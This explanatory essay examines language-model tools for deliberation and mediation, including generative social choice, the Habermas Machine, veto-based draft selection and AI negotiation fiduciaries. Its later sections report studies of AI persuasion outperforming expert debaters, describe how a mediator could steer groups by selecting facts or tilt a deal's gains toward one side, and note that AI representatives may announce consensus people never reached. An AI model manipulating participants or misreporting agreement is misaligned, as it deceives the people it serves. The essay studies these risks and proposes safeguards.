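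The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable winner is rare when a vote covers more than one issue. Roughly, the voters' favourite outcomes have to balance in opposite pairs around the winner, and a small change in one voter's taste can upset the balance. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if there is no stable winner and voters prefer outcomes closer to their own favourite, a series of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other.

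This gives great power to whoever drafts the options. Suppose Elm Street chairs the meeting and the congregations start from a nearly equal split.

| Proposal | Elm Street | Mill Road | Station Road | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First | 0 | 50 | 50 | Mill Road and Station Road |
| Second | 49 | 51 | 0 | Elm Street and Mill Road |
| Third | 99 | 0 | 1 | Elm Street and Station Road |

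Elm Street ends up with 99, although each step had majority support. The trick works only if the others judge each proposal as it comes. If Mill Road foresaw the third proposal, it would reject the second, which offers it only 1 more than it already has. But people can't easily look ahead when someone else can keep producing options they have never seen.

A short list prevents endless cycling, but it gives even more power to whoever writes it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. Voters could choose only to stay or to leave, even if some intermediate arrangement would have had much more support.

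### Letting a model write the options

A language model can write any number of intermediate options. Fish and colleagues use one to produce a short list of statements that together represent a population's opinions. The model predicts how any participant would rate any statement, and it writes statements that a given number of participants would all rate highly.

Suppose 100 people take part and the list has room for five statements. The method then works like this:

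1. Find a statement and a group of 20 people such that the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain, until everyone has a statement.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the method guarantees that whenever 20 people would all rate the same statement "excellent", at least one of them receives a statement they rate at least that highly. All 20 are still available at the start of the first round that sets any of them aside, so the method could choose their statement in that round. If it chooses another, everyone it sets aside in that round, including at least one of the 20, must rate that statement "excellent" or better.

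The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of. But it is rather weak, since the other 19 people may get statements they like less.

Real models make mistakes. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Given two ratings that differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

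A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a large population it has to work from samples. Fish and colleagues prove that sampling can fail when the space of statements is too rich. For every sample there may be some statement that appeals strongly to the people in it and to nobody else, and these narrow statements can make it hard to find the few that would be widely popular. Finding a representative list may then take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the population. Fish and colleagues think real opinions have too much structure for this to happen. For example, if people differ along three dimensions, the sample can stay the same size however many people there are.

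In August 2024 the researchers used the method to summarise the views of 100 Americans on abortion. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of these people, 84 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the original answers and wrote five statements without the algorithm, the figure was 78, so most of the success seems to have come from the model.

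The list is a good map of the conflict, but a legislature that received these five statements would still have to pass one law.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on small groups of British people, usually five to a group, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

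Each participant writes a short opinion in private and never talks to the others directly. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants vote on several statements produced this way and write criticisms of the one they choose. The machine then revises that statement, and they vote again.

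Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine could beat a professional. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two thirds of the time. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a model that is now very old.

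The process brought groups slightly closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group who supported a position and the percentage who opposed it. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the effect is about the same as one person in every five groups joining the majority. Agreement did not increase among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But people also moved closer together in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

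The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. In the groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Even so, the majority gained supporters in about 30 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

The researchers also recruited 200 people representative of the British population to discuss nine issues over three weeks. There was some evidence that opinions moved in a common direction on five issues, including prisons and asylum. Opinions on Brexit did not move. This is discouraging for resolving value conflicts, because the machine had the least effect where people were probably most entrenched.

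Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise consensus may undermine deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer discussion towards consensus. In Habermas's theory, people need some shared understanding before they can argue properly, and they may still disagree afterwards.

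A later experiment gives this objection some support. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three language models that helped people discuss sustainable development in Greek. All three were equally good at leading people to a consensus, but two of them tended to propose statements further from the participants' original views. Measuring only how often people agreed would not have revealed this difference.

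Consensus can also be empty. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that in a large group, a machine designed to win endorsement may write short, bland statements. All three congregations could agree that Sunday mornings are precious without getting closer to deciding when the bells may ring. A more useful statement might set out both what they agree on and what they still dispute, and the paper also counts such a statement as common ground.

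### Majorities, vetoes and the pool of drafts

The Habermas Machine chooses among drafts with the Schulze method, a voting rule in which a draft that beats every other head-to-head, however narrowly, always wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think this is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because a slight majority can override everyone else. They prefer the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives every group power to block drafts in proportion to its size. A group with 40 per cent of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 60 per cent of the pool to it.

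Suppose 60 people from Elm Street and 40 from Mill Road have to choose among 100 drafts. Ninety-nine are polite, and one describes Mill Road's doctrine as heresy. If everybody from Elm Street slightly prefers the insulting draft, it wins under the Schulze method. Mill Road can block it under the veto rule, because all 40 of its members prefer the other 99 drafts.

But each group's power now depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the drafter supplies 70 insulting drafts and 30 polite ones, and everyone at Elm Street prefers every insulting draft to every polite one. Elm Street has 60 per cent of the voters, so it can block a draft if its members all prefer more than 40 per cent of the pool to that draft. It can therefore block every polite draft, so an insulting one is certain to win. The Schulze method is less sensitive to flooding because exact copies of a draft don't affect the result,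 although it would also choose an insulting draft in this case.

Chooi and colleagues accept that people must be able to trust the source of the drafts. They suggest, among other things, picking participants at random and having the model write from each one's point of view, which takes some discretion away from the drafter. Yet if everyone at Elm Street wanted an insult, about 60 per cent of the drafts would be insulting, and Elm Street would still get its way. The veto rule can protect a minority from a majority's mild preferences, but not from a majority united in hostility.

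The number of drafts also matters. The Habermas Machine generated 16 drafts for each statement and showed people four statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that it is easier to write a good draft than to recognise one. If we tolerate an error of 5 percentage points in each group's blocking power and ignore constant factors, about 20 random drafts are enough to include a good one, but reliably identifying it takes about 400. Their tests used preferences that ChatGPT generated for simulated people, so we don't yet know how the rule works with real people's preferences.

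### Secrets that are safe to tell

A statement of principles doesn't necessarily settle who gives up what. To find good trades, a mediator has to know what each side wants, but the parties have reason to hide it. For example, a buyer who admits to being in a hurry will probably pay more.

An *information fiduciary* is a go-between to whom the parties disclose their interests in confidence, and who may not use the information against them. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko tested whether a language model could do this job. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over a geography teacher's sale of a web domain to a small business. For some of the pairs that reached a deal, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person separately for three minutes and proposed a revised deal. The original deal stood unless both accepted the new one.

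The timing, which comes from a 1985 proposal by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa, lets both sides speak more openly. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention an urgent deadline without having to pay more. The seller, who had avoided looking eager, can admit to wanting a quick sale too. The first deal also protects both sides, as a binding lease would have protected Mill Road during the renovation.

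Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, but the model added terms such as closing dates, payment methods and help with the transfer, which few people had thought to include. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 with the fiduciary and 4.90 without it. An older computer system had much less success with the same idea. Of 163 pairs who had reached an inefficient deal, only 21 used it to agree on a better one. That system relied on preferences people had stated before the talks, and it required them to negotiate with each other again.

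Yang and Nyarko take acceptance of the new deals as a sign that they left at least one side better off and neither worse off, but nobody scored the deals to check. Participants knew that the system was looking for "win-win" improvements, and the comparison group had no interview. Some of the extra satisfaction may therefore have come from the attention of being interviewed or from the "win-win" label. The deals were also for the sale of a web domain, which doesn't involve a conflict of principles.

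In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a dispute closer to a moral quarrel. They had 164 people each play an online seller whose customer, played by GPT-4o, complained about receiving the wrong basketball shirt for a sick nephew. The two sides argued over a refund, the hostile reviews they had written about each other, and who should apologise. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had another participant as mediator, and some had no mediator.

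The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human novices did, and they suggested more trades. Their advantage in joint gains was only marginally significant. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue. But when Hale and Gratch asked participants for their priorities again after the dispute, the answers matched the earlier ones only moderately well. A mediator that relies on what people wanted at the start may therefore look for the wrong trade.

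A fiduciary also has more power than its modest role suggests. Suppose the first deal gives each side a payoff of 5, and the fiduciary finds three improvements: (9, 5.1), (7, 7) and (5.1, 9). Both sides would accept any of them over the first deal, and neither sees the alternatives, so the fiduciary decides how to divide the gain and can give nearly all of it to one side.

It matters who the fiduciary works for. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko reply that this objection is weaker for a service that handles a single transaction and doesn't make money from what people tell it. Their experiment fits that description, but a commercial service might have one party as a regular customer and deal with the other only once.

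### What the designers have to decide

Suppose five people rate three drafts of a rule on bell-ringing from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Ratings | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 5, 4, 3 | 32 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |
| C | 1, 1, 7, 7, 7 | 23 | 1 |

A system that adds up the ratings picks A. One that prioritizes the least satisfied person picks B. Majority voting picks C, because the last three people prefer it to both A and B. An early version of the Habermas Machine could use either of the first two rules or something in between, and *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to search for wording that suits the least satisfied participant.

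The first two rules require comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which is also a difficulty for the egalitarian bargaining rule. They also reward exaggeration. If the last three people claim that C deserves 10 and A deserves 0, the totals become 20, 30 and 32, and C wins. Rankings prevent this kind of exaggeration, but they give the first two people's strong dislike of C no more weight than the others' slight preference for it.

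A system could try to avoid taking sides by offering only the Pareto frontier. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, set aside those that others beat in every respect, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This is useful and fairly neutral, but it doesn't narrow the choice much in a value conflict. None of the three drafts on bell-ringing is better than another for everybody, so all three stay on the list.

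Designers also have to decide what happens if people don't agree. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the old deal stands. In the Habermas Machine, some statement always wins, and nobody can refuse it. If the bells at Elm Street keep ringing from 6 o'clock unless everyone accepts a change, Elm Street has a veto. If they must stay silent until there is an agreement, Mill Road has one. Designers who promise to leave nobody worse off therefore make a political choice when they decide what "worse off" is measured against.

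Threats make this choice harder. A mediator that takes Elm Street's loudspeakers into account will recommend giving the street's residents more of the rent from the shared hall, which gives everyone a reason to buy loudspeakers. A mediator that ignores threats will recommend equal shares, but Elm Street's residents may refuse to use it. Ignoring threats is therefore more practical for a court or a town council, which can require people to take part, than for a service they are free to leave.

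Some preferences are objections to what other people do in private, as in Sen's story of Prude and Lewd. Suppose 10 people in a town hold a ceremony at home that is worth 8 to each of them, and the other 90 people would each feel better by 1 if it stopped. A system that adds up everyone's ratings will recommend a ban, by 90 to 80, unless it leaves out the neighbours' disapproval. A language model trained to predict how people will rate a statement will include that disapproval by default. The town could first agree on a list of private matters that are not open to a vote, though people will also disagree about what belongs on the list.

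Finally, someone has to decide where the drafts come from. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine avoided exact repeats but had no other mechanism to make its drafts diverse. They would like the pool to reflect the group's range of opinion. Participants could also add their own drafts, and the system could publish the drafts it rejected so people could see whether it had left out something better.

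Some people may also be represented less well than others. Tessler and colleagues point out that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Like the people with weaker agents in Project Deal, these participants might not notice. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the model thinks they would rank the drafts and letting them correct it. But the more control people have over these predictions, the more easily they can manipulate the result. For example, someone who learns that the revised statements give extra weight to dissent may pretend to object.

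### Changing minds instead of representing them

A mediator that aims for high ratings can earn them by writing a statement closer to what people already think or by moving people's views closer to the statement. We can't tell from the ratings alone which happened, because people give them after reading the statement.

AI systems are now very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed nearly 19,000 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind or get them to donate money. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions on British policy by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an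 AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which a mediator would not have, so the experiments show what a biased or badly trained mediator could do rather than what mediators normally do. They also suggest that such a mediator would persuade by writing more, and faster, than people do. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it.

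*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI also persuaded people mainly through the facts it presented, and much less by tailoring messages to each person. A mediator might therefore be able to steer a group without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. But people who learn relevant facts may reasonably change their minds, so a change of opinion is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

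The evidence on actual mediators is more reassuring. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found no link between the slant of the Habermas Machine's statements and the direction people moved, and participants almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. But that machine was much weaker than today's models, and it wrote short statements instead of holding conversations. An AI system that interviews or coaches each person in private, as in many newer proposals, would be better able to persuade them.

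*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people reflected on a policy with the help of AI before discussing it in a group. By the end, their opinions had moved about as far as those of people who had no such help. This suggests that the AI may not have steered their opinions, although the two groups' opinions could have moved equally far in different directions.

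Researchers can rule out persuasion by testing a mediator on simulated people whose opinions never change. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) does this with simulated lawmakers, who can come to like the mediator's revised statement better only if the statement itself improves. But simulated groups can reach agreement more often than real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, with a language model in place of each person. In the comparisons that treated people and models most alike, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

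This risk also applies to systems such as the one in *Habermolt* (2026), where AI representatives deliberate so that people can spend less time reading and writing. If the representatives agree too easily, they may announce a consensus that the people they represent never reached.

One simple safeguard is to record people's opinions before they see any draft and later ask them whether the final statement reflects what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest having a second AI system criticise the AI mediator's statements, or having a human mediator edit the drafts. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies would remove its advantage over trained debaters but leave it as persuasive as they are.

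People can also protect themselves by not taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics don't join, the final statement will leave out their views.

Another proposal in the 2026 paper is to break a large deliberation into parts that people can check. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each group of ten tables, and finally across the ten groups. Everyone could read the statement from their own table and see what became of it at the next level.

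This makes the process easier to inspect, but it gives power to whoever assigns the seats. If a bare majority decides at every level, a faction needs six people at a table, six tables in a group and six of the ten groups, so 216 well-placed people could decide the result for all 1,000. Drawing lots for the seats would make this very unlikely, as long as the residents can check the draw.
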